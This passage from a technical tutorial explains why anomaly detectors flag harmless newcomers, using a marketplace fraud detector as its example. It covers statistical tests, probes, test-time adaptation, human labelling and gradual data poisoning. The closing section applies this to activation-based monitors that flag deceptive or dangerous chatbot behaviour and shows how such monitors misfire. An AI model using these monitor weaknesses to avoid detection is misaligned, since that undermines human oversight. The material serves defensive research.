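f = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If both groups follow normal distributions, the AUROC for that entry is Φ(√f), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A ratio f of 1 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84. Computing the ratio is a quick way to find which of several hundred entries differ most between the groups.

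The ratio for a single entry can miss differences that involve several entries at once. Suppose two entries each have a variance of 9 in both groups and a covariance of 8.9, and the frauds' averages are 1 higher in the first entry and 1 lower in the second. Each entry alone has a ratio of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.59. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives a ratio of 10 and an AUROC of 0.999. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of the ratio that finds the best weighted sum of the entries. For groups of equal size, the weights are proportional to (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the groups' covariance matrices and μ₁ and μ₂ are their mean vectors.

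Even the best combination fails if the groups have the same average. For example, if the drone sellers sit close to a point and the frauds form a ring centered on it, every Fisher ratio is 0, even though the distance from that point separates the groups perfectly.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) introduced as a test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, detects the ring because it compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two points. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. For n drone sellers xᵢ and m frauds yⱼ, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate

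MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) / (n(n − 1)) + Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′) / (m(m − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (nm)

The first two sums leave out each point's similarity to itself. With γ = 1, two drone sellers at 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0.37, as do two frauds at 2 and 3. The average similarity between the groups is 0.10, so MMD² is 0.37 + 0.37 − 2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.53. Shuffling the group labels, as in OWAD's shift test, gives a p-value.

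An MMD value is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the kernel and the number of entries. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) simulated two bell-shaped groups whose centres were 1 unit apart along a single entry. As they added entries that didn't differ, the test detected the difference less often, whatever the value of γ. With γ² = 2d, where d is the number of entries, the true MMD² for these groups falls from 0.118 with two entries to 0.0036 with a hundred, even though the best achievable AUROC is 0.76 in both cases.

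The marketplace also needs to compare phone sellers with frauds, because a low MMD between phone sellers and drone sellers isn't enough to show that the false alarms have been fixed. An encoder that maps every seller to the same point gives an MMD of zero for both pairs, so it can't distinguish frauds from harmless sellers.

A *classifier two-sample test* checks whether a classifier can tell the two groups apart. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label equal numbers of examples from each group, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are identical, each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. With 40 test sellers, 26 or more correct answers would occur by chance 4% of the time, so the marketplace needs an accuracy of at least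 65% for significance at the 5% level.

They also estimate how often the test succeeds. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the test has n examples and the significance level is α, the chance of detecting a difference is about

Φ((ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

With a true accuracy of 60% and 40 test sellers, this comes to 35%. A more flexible classifier can find more complicated differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for the test.

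A classifier may also succeed for an irrelevant reason. If the confirmed frauds joined over a two-year period and the drone sellers all joined last month, the classifier can separate them almost perfectly by account age. That wouldn't help the marketplace recognise a fraudster who joined last month.

### A difference between groups may not separate individuals

All of these tests can detect differences that are too small to be useful. Suppose one entry of the representation follows a bell curve in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, and the frauds' average is 0.1 higher. With 10,000 sellers in each group, the averages differ by seven standard errors, and the p-value is about one in a trillion. But the AUROC is only 0.53, and a threshold that catches 90% of the frauds also flags 88% of the drone sellers.

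A small p-value is evidence that the two distributions differ, but it doesn't mean that a detector can tell a given drone seller from a fraud. The held-out AUROC more directly measures how well a detector can separate the two.

Inputs can vary in the same directions and still be separable. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, changed the lighting and backgrounds of normal product images and found the 32 directions, out of 768, in which the features moved most. They then measured how far the features of small patches in test images lay from the expected normal features. By chance, about 4% of the squared deviation should fall in those 32 directions. In tests with vision transformers, the share was 37 to 48% for patches with defects and 32 to 44% for normal patches.

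Defects and changes in lighting evidently move the features in much the same directions. But when Cao and colleagues removed all 32 directions, defective and normal patches still differed in how far they deviated, and the ratio between their deviations changed by less than 5% on the main dataset.

### The order of diagnosis

A detector has three places where it can lose the difference between drone sellers and frauds. The raw features may not contain it, the encoder may discard it, or the score may ignore it. The quickest check starts at the end, because the threshold is the cheapest part to change:

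1. Compute the AUROC of the deployed score for anomalies against novel benign inputs. If it is high, test a new threshold.
2. If it is low, train a classifier to separate the same two groups by their representations, and measure its AUROC on held-out inputs.
3. Do the same with the raw features.

If the first AUROC is 0.95, the threshold is probably misplaced. The marketplace can raise the threshold until the detector flags few enough drone sellers, then count how many frauds it still catches, including those that involve laptops and phones. If the detector misses too many, the marketplace may need a separate threshold for drone sellers and a reliable way to recognise them. An AUROC of 0.10 would also mean that the score separates the groups, but in the wrong order, which no threshold can fix.

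The classifier in the second step is a *probe*, a small model that researchers train on the outputs of a frozen network to find out what information those outputs contain. It is usually a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the entries. Long and colleagues trained theirs on half of the images from new classes and an equal number from familiar ones, then measured its AUROC on the rest. This took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. They chose a linear probe because image classifiers usually end in a linear layer.

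Deep SVDD doesn't end in a linear layer, so a linear probe can do worse than the detector's own score. In the ring example, the probe's AUROC would be about 0.5 and the distance score's would be 1. Giving the probe the squared distance from c as an extra input solves this, because the probe can then reproduce the score if nothing better is available.

For this diagnosis, the probe has to compare harmless unfamiliar inputs with anomalies. Long and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with familiar ones, and their probe reached 0.987 on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs of familiar objects. If the corruption is harmless, that result means the network registers a change the user wants it to ignore. It does not show whether the same network could tell a corrupted photograph from a real anomaly.

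The probe on the raw features should use the same training and test inputs as the probe on the representation. It often has to be more flexible, since a weighted sum of pixel values is of little use for recognising objects. Decision trees are a reasonable choice for tables, and a separate pretrained network for images. The encoder computes the representation from the raw features, so the representation can't contain information that they lack. If the probe on the representation has a clearly higher AUROC, the probe on the raw features is therefore too weak. For a graph detector, the raw features must include those of the node's neighbours, because the encoder uses them too.

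### Three invented cases

Suppose three marketplaces run these checks on honest drone sellers and frauds. All three deployed scores have an AUROC of 0.55, but the causes differ:

| Raw features | Representation | Deployed score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | The scoring layer ignores the difference |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.55 | The encoder discards the difference |
| 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | The features lack the difference, or the probe is too weak to find it |

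When the results are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.55, the representation contains the difference between the two groups, but the score loses it. This happens in Deep SVDD if c is at (0, 0), the drone sellers lie near (0, 6) and the frauds lie near (6, 0). Both groups score about 36, their squared distance from c, even though a diagonal line separates them. The marketplace can keep its encoder and change how it computes the score, for instance by refitting the last step with labelled drone sellers.

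Long and colleagues found this pattern on SSB-hard, a collection of images from classes the network had not seen. Their probe reached 0.968, while the best of ten existing scores reached 0.772. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, traced part of such gaps to irrelevant features. When they computed the Mahalanobis distance from only the most useful directions in the representation, which they chose using the new images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average across four networks.

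Both experiments separate new classes from familiar ones, so their figures don't apply to separating harmless new inputs from anomalies. But the experiments show that a score can fail badly even when the representation it uses contains the necessary information.

With results of 0.95, 0.58 and 0.55, a new score would help little, because the encoder loses most of the difference before scoring begins. Feature collapse can cause this loss. The marketplace would have to retrain or replace the encoder, using training data or an objective for which the missing features are useful.

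Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. This task doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and a distance score on the network's features detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

Long and colleagues trained one encoder to treat 100 dog breeds as a single class alongside 99 other classes, and another to treat each of the 100 breeds as its own class. They tested fifteen methods on breeds that neither encoder had seen. Every method scored between 0.50 and 0.53 with the first encoder, but thirteen scored above 0.70 with the second. Because so many methods failed with one encoder and improved with the other, the encoder is the likely cause. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, though, because the second encoder also trained without the images of other objects.

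A bigger encoder may not remove the overlap. Li and colleagues tested networks of many sizes, and even with features from the largest, which had trained on images from across the internet, a linear probe fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features, which is too strong, because a linear probe gives only a lower limit on how well the groups can be separated, and a curved boundary might do better.

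Results of 0.56, 0.55 and 0.55 are the hardest to interpret. The features may not contain the difference. In Ho's example, people can sort seashells by shape, but the shape doesn't reveal what time of day someone collected them. If so, no classifier can correct the problem, and other features are needed. For example, the marketplace could check whether buyers confirm that their drones arrived, or send unfamiliar sellers to an investigator.

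Before paying for new data, a team should rule out a weak probe. It can try a more flexible one, or add an artificial difference of known size to the features and check whether the probe detects it. It can also ask an investigator to separate drone sellers from frauds using only the features in the table. If the investigator succeeds, the features contain enough information to distinguish the two groups.

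Real results will often fall between these cases. With AUROCs of 0.85, 0.74 and 0.62, the encoder and the scoring layer lose about the same amount. The probes show only what information is available, so the marketplace should confirm its diagnosis by changing only the suspected part and rerunning the whole detector. That test should include familiar sellers, because a new score that separates drone sellers from frauds might start to flag phone sellers.

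### What twenty anomalies can show

The marketplace has forty confirmed frauds. If it trains the probe on half of them, it has 20 left for the test. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error of an AUROC of A, measured with m anomalies and n newcomers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 200 drone sellers in the test, the 95% confidence intervals are as follows (calculated on the log-odds scale, which keeps them between 0 and 1):

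| Measured AUROC | Interval with 20 anomalies | Interval with 80 anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.62 |

Twenty frauds are enough to distinguish a representation with an AUROC of 0.93 from one with 0.58, but too few to tell whether 0.58 is better than chance. With so few frauds, a result of 0.75 could mean that the representation keeps most of the difference or very little of it. Increasing the number of drone sellers from 200 to 2,000 hardly helps. The interval for 0.58 is still 0.45 to 0.70, because the small number of frauds limits the precision.

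These intervals assume that the frauds are independent. If 15 of the 20 belong to one ring and behave alike, the test has closer to six independent examples than 20. The whole ring should also be kept in either the training data or the test data. If it is split between them, the probe may score well only because the test accounts resemble ones it was trained on.

The intervals also don't include the variation due to how the data happened to be split. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that classifier tests are poorly suited to small datasets because they can't use every example for the test. Cross-validation helps by dividing the data into, say, five parts and holding out each in turn, so every fraud is tested once. To compare two AUROCs from the same sellers, the marketplace can resample those sellers many times and recompute the difference each time, which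 is more reliable than checking whether the two intervals overlap.

A linear probe can easily overfit a small sample. If the representation has at least 39 entries, the probe can almost always separate 20 frauds from 20 drone sellers perfectly in training, even with random labels. Only the held-out result is informative, and it too becomes misleading if the marketplace tries many probes and reports the best. With 20 frauds and 200 drone sellers in the test, the best of ten probes that score sellers at random would have an average AUROC of about 0.60. The marketplace therefore has to choose the probe, layer and penalty on large weights using only the training data.

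Group balance affects accuracy much more than AUROC, because a probe that misses every fraud can still be highly accurate when frauds are rare. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) explains that a classifier trained to minimise its overall error can make a poor test for this reason, and suggests adjusting its cutoff. Giving both groups the same total weight in training has a similar effect. The mix within each group still matters for AUROC, because a result from a group made up mostly of camera-drone sellers may not apply to sellers of racing drones.

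A diagnosis based on one kind of unfamiliar input may not hold for another. When Li and colleagues picked the 32 most useful directions for detecting one set of new images, detection of two other sets got worse. They also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters or mice.

The marketplace can test for this by training the probe on several kinds of honest newcomer and measuring its AUROC on a kind left out of training. If the probe reaches 0.93 on drone sellers it has not seen but only 0.60 on Christmas tree sellers, a score refitted to drone sellers would probably still produce false alarms for the tree sellers.

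## Ways to reduce these false alarms and what they risk

Refitting an anomaly detector to accommodate drone sellers also lowers the scores of everyone who resembles them, including fraudsters. Other corrections carry the same risk, whether they change the training data, the representation, the model in use or which records people label.

### The price of accepting a new group

Suppose 10,000 sellers join the marketplace in a new category, 9,900 of them honest and 100 fraudulent. The detector flags them all, and investigators check each one for €10, or €100,000 in total. If the marketplace instead retrains the detector to accept the whole group, it avoids the 9,900 false alarms but misses the 100 frauds. Leaving aside what delays cost honest sellers, this pays off only if the average fraud does less than €1,000 of damage.

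Summary figures make the choice look easier than it is. Suppose the detector catches 810 of 900 frauds in familiar groups and all 100 in the new group. Calling everyone in the new group honest is right 99% of the time and lowers the overall catch rate from 91% to 81%, but the detector then misses every fraud in that group.

A better correction would separate frauds from honest sellers within the group. Suppose a second score catches 60 of the 100 frauds and flags 5% of the honest sellers, or 495. Investigators then check 555 sellers, about nine per fraud found instead of 100. This works only if the features differ between frauds and honest sellers, which the marketplace can test with a probe.

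### Broader training data and artificial anomalies

The most direct fix is to add harmless examples of the missing kind to the training data. Random collection fills gaps slowly, as the Good–Turing estimate showed, so the marketplace would have to seek out drone sellers specifically and check them for fraud. If it adds 2,000 drone sellers and 1% are undetected frauds, the detector will be trained on 20 frauds as examples of normal behaviour.

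Adding new kinds of normal data can also make a detector accept wrong combinations of familiar features. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* describes bottles of three juice flavours, each with a matching fruit icon. A classifier that learns them all as one normal class may accept any icon with any juice, including a banana on cherry juice. The study therefore clusters the normal images and gives each cluster its own class, which raised the average AUROC over five kinds of product from 92.9% to 94.9%.

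The same study, from October 2026, also trains on artificial anomalies, so it needs no real ones:

1. A person describes a correct product, such as a box with one pushpin in each of its 15 compartments.
2. A language model proposes 20 ways to break that description and writes an editing instruction for each.
3. An image editor applies one instruction to each normal photograph, for example by adding a second pushpin to a compartment.
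4. A person, helped by a vision-language model, discards edits that did not produce a valid anomaly.
5. A classifier learns to separate the normal classes from the types of anomaly. The anomaly score is 1 minus the total probability of the normal classes.

CSAD and SALAD also train on artificial anomalies, but their scores still depend partly on how far an image is from normal ones. The new classifier instead compares evidence for normal classes with evidence for anomalies. Each edited photograph has largely the same lighting as its original, so brightness does little to distinguish them. This may explain why the classifier tolerates dim light, although the study did not test this separately.

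When the test images were randomly darkened or shrunk, the classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.8 points, from 94.9% to 94.1%, while CSAD and SALAD lost about 30 points or more. A version of the classifier trained without similar changes in brightness and size lost 0.7 points, from 93.2% to 92.5%, so the small drop doesn't seem to be due to the original having trained on such changes.

On unaltered images, however, CSAD and SALAD did better than either version. Given a random pair of one defective and one sound product, the new classifier gives the sound one the higher anomaly score 5.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% for CSAD. A factory with constant lighting would therefore get more than twice as many of these errors from the new classifier as from CSAD, even though the new classifier is more robust.

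The artificial anomalies cover only what the person and the language model thought of, and the study did not separately measure how well the classifier detects other kinds. It also did not test new kinds of defect-free products. A bottle of pineapple juice, for example, might get a very high or very low score, for the same reason that the two-feature classifier was overconfident about drone sellers and Christmas tree sellers.

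### Filtering out irrelevant variation

Changing how a detector represents images can make it ignore lighting without the need for synthetic anomalies. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, which introduced the ADShift benchmark in 2023, proposed one such method, GNL. It builds on RD4AD, in which a student network learns to match a frozen teacher network. GNL makes several altered copies of each normal training image and penalises the student for representing them differently from the original. At test time, it also adjusts the distribution of a test image's features towards that of a normal image.

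Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Filter or Compensate* that GNL creates a new mismatch. The student learns to ignore lighting, but the teacher still responds to it, so the two differ more in dim light even when the product has no defects. The paper's method, FiCo, trains the student's main layers to filter out information such as lighting, then uses small added modules to restore it before comparing the student with the teacher, so that ideally only defects cause a mismatch.

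The table gives AUROCs in percent from their experiments, with the altered conditions averaged here:

| Images | RD4AD | GNL | FiCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods, unaltered | 98.6 | 97.7 | 98.8 |
| Manufactured goods, altered | 94.9 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Seven kinds of subject, photographs | 81.5 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
| Seven kinds of subject, art, cartoons and sketches | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 84.6 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
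| CIFAR-10, altered | 66.7 | 68.1 | 68.8 |

On CIFAR-10, both corrections made the detector worse on unaltered photographs. FiCo's advantage over GNL may also be smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues reran GNL and got lower results on some images than those in the original GNL paper. On sketches, for example, GNL scored 58.1% in their rerun and 62.4% in the original paper, while FiCo scored 62.3%.

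NFAD, from August 2026, makes the filtering explicit and leaves the trained networks unchanged. Cao and colleagues alter the brightness, contrast, colour or background of normal images and subtract each original's features from those of its altered copy. The content is the same in both, so what remains is mostly the effect of the alteration. They find the 16 directions in which features move most when the colours or lighting change, and another 16 for changes of background. If the columns of V are these 32 directions and r is the difference between the teacher's and the student's features, NFAD replaces r with

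r′ = r − VVᵀr

For example, suppose r has two entries and lighting affects only the first. A sound product in dim light has r = (3, 1) and a defective one has r = (3, 4), so their lengths are 3.2 and 5.0. Removing the first entry leaves lengths of 1 and 4, which are much easier to separate. But a defect with r = (3, 0) would be left with length 0, and the detector would miss it. Removing the 32 directions carries the same risk, because they also contain much of the deviation that defects cause.

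Cao and colleagues tested NFAD on AeBAD-S, which contains photographs of aircraft engine blades with real changes in background, lighting and viewpoint. The filter raised the average AUROC from 86.7% to 91.0%. NFAD reached 95.6% with new backgrounds and 91.7% with new lighting, but only 86.0% with new viewpoints, which the artificial alterations had not covered. In the same test, FiCo scored 75.7%, below the 81.1% of the older RD4AD. FiCo's gains on artificially altered images evidently did not carry over to these real changes.

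When NFAD removed 32 directions for each type of alteration instead of 8, its AUROC rose from 89.8% to 91.4%, but its score for locating the defect within the image fell from 91.1% to 90.0%. To locate defects, NFAD therefore removes only the directions that tend to change across the whole image, and removes less of them when the deviation is concentrated in one place.

None of these methods solves the problem of drone sellers. A factory can darken a photograph and know that the product is still sound, but no simple alteration turns an honest phone seller into an honest drone seller. If the marketplace removed every direction in which phone sellers and drone sellers differ, it would also remove any evidence of fraud in those directions.

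### Adapting the model in use

*Test-time adaptation* uses the unlabelled data a detector receives after deployment, which may include the drone sellers. TUNE adapts a graph detector's input features, while other methods also update the model.

*When Model Meets New Normals* (Kim, Park and Choo, 2024) proposes M2N2, a method for time series. M2N2 subtracts a running average from the incoming data, so that a lasting change in level stops looking abnormal. It also keeps training the model on stretches of data that score below the alarm threshold.

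The running average can hide a long attack. Suppose a server's traffic rises by 50 requests a second and stays there, and each new stretch of data gets a weight of 10% in the average. After ten stretches, the average has risen by 65% of that amount, so the traffic is only about 17 requests a second above it. This happens whether the extra requests come from new customers or from an attacker. Training only on data with low scores gives some protection against learning from attacks, but it also excludes harmless data that trigger alarms.

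Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, try to get more from the unlabelled data of tables. Their method, RTTAD, starts with an autoencoder that hides parts of each record. It learns to reconstruct both the original record and the representation that the encoder would give the complete record. In use, the software scores all the test records and picks two groups:

- *Pseudo-normal* records have very low scores, so RTTAD trains the model to reconstruct them better.
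- *Pseudo-anomalous* records have very high scores, so RTTAD trains the model to reconstruct them worse.

The method excludes the records in between from the update. A second term pulls the representations of pseudo-normal records towards their three nearest neighbours among known normal records and pushes those of pseudo-anomalous records away. The method then adds the pseudo-normal records to the known normal ones, rescores everything and repeats the process.

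RTTAD pushes up the error on pseudo-anomalous records by subtracting it from the loss, and that error can grow without limit. Ruff and colleagues found that a similar loss diverged when they designed Deep SAD. RTTAD therefore depends on stopping after a limited number of rounds.

### Why confident selection can miss newcomers

Suppose RTTAD treats scores below 3 as confidently normal and scores above 6 as confidently abnormal:

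| Sellers | Score | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest phone sellers | 0 to 1 | Lowers their scores |
| Honest tablet sellers | 2 | Lowers their scores |
| Honest console sellers | 4 | Leaves them out |
| Frauds | 7 | Raises their scores |
| Honest drone sellers | 8 | Raises their scores |

The marketplace wanted to fix the false alarms on drone sellers, but the update makes them worse. It helps the tablet sellers, who would not have triggered an alarm anyway. Repeated rounds may help the console sellers if learning about tablets brings their score below 3. The drone sellers could benefit only if changes to the shared weights lowered their scores by more than the update directly raised them.

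Huang and colleagues checked how many of RTTAD's confident choices were correct on four datasets. On pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, only 7% of the pseudo-anomalous records in the first round were real anomalies, and none were in the next three rounds, so almost all the records RTTAD pushed away were harmless. On fetal heart rate measurements, both the pseudo-anomalous and pseudo-normal groups contained mistakes. In two of the first four rounds, about a quarter of the pseudo-normal records were anomalies. A random choice from the whole test set would have done about as well, because at least 22% of its records were anomalies.

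RTTAD still improved detection overall in Huang and colleagues' tests. Its AUROC averaged 84.1% across 15 datasets, compared with 78.3% without adaptation and 80.7% for the best other method. Adaptation helped on 13 of the 15, including pendigits, where it raised the AUROC from 41% to 73% despite the wrong labels. The accuracy of these labels alone therefore doesn't predict whether adaptation will help.

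The ablations, in which Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method, don't show whether confident selection caused the gains:

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.1% |
| No adaptation | 78.3% |
| No second reconstruction task | 68.0% |
| Adaptation without retaining old normal patterns | 65.9% |
| Adaptation without the nearest-neighbour term | 64.3% |

The last version still selects confident records and treats the two groups differently, yet it does much worse than no adaptation. This drop shows that selecting confident records is not enough to make adaptation safe, although Huang and colleagues take it as a warning against blind adaptation. To test the effect of selection, they would have to keep everything else the same and update on all records or on randomly chosen ones.

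They came closest when they added a filter that discarded some of the selected records as unreliable. Discarding 10% to 40% of them lowered the average AUROC in every case, to between 77.1% and 82.9%, but discarding 40% raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.639 to 0.663. Whether the filter helped therefore depends on the measure. The filter also used two extra networks, which could make their own errors.

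Huang and colleagues included unfamiliar but harmless records in their tests by clustering the normal records, training on part of the largest cluster and using the other clusters only for testing. But they report no separate false positive rate for the withheld clusters, so the gains could come from ranking familiar records better. Even selecting normal records perfectly might not be enough, since updates with true labels clearly helped in only half of the cases in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*.

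### Choosing which records people label

People with enough information can tell the drone sellers from the frauds, but they can't check everyone. OWAD therefore looks for a small set of new records that accounts for the difference between the new sample and the older, checked one.

OWAD gives each record a weight m between 0 and 1, where 1 means OWAD keeps it. It adjusts the weights with three aims. First, the records kept from the old and new samples should together have nearly the same histogram of calibrated outputs as the whole new sample. Second, OWAD should keep many old records and few new ones, since only the new ones need labels. Third, each weight should end up close to 0 or 1. (The published formula for this last aim seems to have the wrong sign, since minimising it would push the weights towards 0.5.) In the example by Han and colleagues, OWAD keeps three of five old records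 and asks people to label two of five new ones. OWAD excludes any anomalies they find from the update.

OWAD selects sellers using only the detector's outputs, so it can't distinguish a drone seller from a fraud with the same score. If it picks 20 sellers from a group with 1% frauds, there is an 82% chance that all 20 are honest. In that case, the detector learns from 20 correct labels that this kind of seller is normal, and it may accept the frauds too.

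OWAD also limits how much the update can change what the model already knows. If θᵢ is a weight in the network before the update and θᵢ* is its value afterwards, the new loss is

L + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

where L is the detector's usual loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Ωᵢ measures how strongly a small change in θᵢ would affect the model's outputs on old records. OWAD calculates it as the average of m × (gradient)² over those records, so records that no longer represent normal data count for less. For example, suppose a weight has a gradient of 2 on a record with m = 0.9 and a gradient of 3 on an outdated one with m = 0.1. The two records contribute 3.6 and 0.9. Without m, they would contribute 4 and 9, and the outdated record would do most to stop the weight from changing.

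Han and colleagues compared methods that could each label up to 30% of the new records from a supercomputer's logs. They updated DeepLog once and then counted its errors in that period and in a later one:

| Method | False positives | Missed anomalies | Later false positives | Later missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Retraining on old and new records | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
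| UNLEARN, which trains on past errors | 3,350 | 105 | 7,369 | 26 |
| TRANSCENDENT, which labels records with low conformal p-values | 1,508 | 552 | 3,237 | 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

TRANSCENDENT and OWAD removed almost the same number of false positives in the first period. But compared with the original detector, TRANSCENDENT missed 417 more anomalies, about one for every two false alarms it removed, while OWAD missed 15 fewer. Han and colleagues had adapted TRANSCENDENT to one-class detectors themselves, so its original form might behave differently.

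### The power-grid trial

Han and colleagues also tried OWAD at a large Chinese electricity company between October 2021 and February 2022. They used DeepLog to monitor logs from more than 20 devices and reported results for three. The last column shows the false positives in week 18 after an update in week 9:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
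| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed, according to OWAD |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

Updating the detector reduced false positives in week 18 by 91% on device B and 97% on device C. Han and colleagues traced the change on B to its number of users and its use of a file-transfer service, while C's outputs had changed suddenly after a system update. They estimated that an operator needed about half an hour to label and explain some 200 selected log lines from one device, far fewer than the alarms the detector update prevented.

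The trial shows that one update can keep false alarms low for nine weeks, but not that the detector still caught real anomalies. Han and colleagues had no record of those anomalies, so they measured only false positives, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored better on that measure. They also did not report how well ordinary retraining with the same labels would have worked. On device A, the shift test found no change although false positives had risen from 14 to 79, so the test can miss a gradual increase.

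Labelling new records automatically would save operators even that half hour, but it would bring back the problem of confident selection. If the old model labels new harmless traffic as an attack with high confidence, a new model trained on those labels can learn the same error.

### Gradual poisoning

A detector that learns from the records it accepts also gives attackers a way to change it. In *data poisoning*, an attacker supplies records to influence what a model learns. The attacker can do this gradually, with records that are each only slightly unusual.

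How easily an attacker can shift what a detector accepts depends on how the detector is updated. Suppose a detector with one feature accepts everything within 2 units of a centre, and each update moves the centre towards the average of the accepted records. Legitimate records lie near 0. An attacker who supplies 5% of the accepted records, always at the upper edge, can move the centre only to about 0.1, because the legitimate records keep the average near 0. To make the detector accept an attack at 4, the attacker would have to move the centre to 2, which would require supplying half of all accepted records.

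A detector that remembers individual records is easier to mislead. Suppose it accepts anything within 1 unit of a record it has already accepted, starting with honest records at 0. An attacker submits records at 1, 2, 3 and 4, waiting for an update after each. An attack at 5 then passes after four preparatory records, however many honest sellers there are. RTTAD's growing collection of pseudo-normal records carries a similar risk, although its score doesn't depend on distance alone. The steps that would let it learn about console sellers after tablet sellers could also lead it to accept a new fraud.

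Limiting the size of each update doesn't prevent this. OWAD penalises the squared distance from the previous model, not from the original one. If the importance of a weight stays at 1, moving the weight by 1 in a single update gives a penalty of 1² = 1. Moving it by 0.1 in each of ten updates gives a total penalty of only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. OWAD's human labels provide some protection, but an attacker's preparatory records may look harmless to people too. Han and colleagues left both deliberate attacks and wrong labels to future work.

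### Safeguards

The marketplace can keep its original detector as a *fixed reference model*, which is never trained on new data and so can't be poisoned by it. The marketplace can't rely on this model alone, because it still flags every drone seller. But running it alongside the updated detector shows which sellers the original flags and the updated one accepts. Any fraud that passes because of an update is in this group.

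Investigators can then check a random sample of the group. If 1% of its members are frauds, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to check 299 sellers. With 150 newly accepted sellers a day, they could check ten a day and reach that number in a month. The sample has to be random, because the sellers with the highest scores may not be the ones who are exploiting the update.

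The marketplace should also keep its forty confirmed frauds out of training and rescore them after each update. If the old version caught 36 and the new one catches 29, the update has weakened the detector. This test is quick and needs no new labels. But it covers only known types of fraud, so a perfect result doesn't show that the update is safe for drone sellers.

When a check fails, the marketplace needs to be able to restore an earlier version of its detector. Buyers may take 60 days to report a fraud, so a marketplace that updates its detector every week should keep at least the last nine versions, along with the records that went into each. It can then restore the last version from before the suspicious records arrived. Doing so also brings back the false alarms that later updates had fixed, so the marketplace can update the restored version using only records that investigators have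 confirmed as honest.

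## The same error in monitors of language models

A company that runs a chatbot has much the same problem as the marketplace. It wants to catch the few chats in which its language model helps with something dangerous or deceives the user, but it can't list every form such behavior will take. It could use a monitor that learns what ordinary chats look like inside the model and flags any that differ. Such a monitor can also flag unfamiliar but harmless chats.

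### A normality model of activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, and the entries of these vectors are the model's *activations*. A monitor can use them as its representation z. The developer picks a layer and a token, often the last one, and records z for many *trusted* inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally. The developer then fits a multivariate bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The anomaly score of a new chat is its *Mahalanobis distance* from the mean:

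d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) applies this type of score to odd sentences and derives it from the Gaussian's density. The negative log of the density is d²/2 plus a constant, so inputs at a greater distance have a lower density. If the entries of z are uncorrelated, d² is the sum of each entry's squared deviation divided by its variance. A deviation therefore counts for more in entries that varied little among the trusted inputs.

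*Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses such scores to detect when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine. Some of its methods measure distance, while *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares inputs by how much they depend on the same model parameters. A trusted set still defines what is normal, so a harmless request that relies on parameters no trusted input used could look abnormal too.

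### A recipe request in Swahili

Suppose a monitor records only two activations, z₁ and z₂, which are uncorrelated and average 0 on trusted chats. z₁ varies with the topic and has a variance of 4. z₂ varies with the language and has a variance of only 0.01, because nearly all the trusted chats are in English. The squared distance is z₁²/4 + z₂²/0.01. If both activations follow bell curves, a distance threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of familiar chats.

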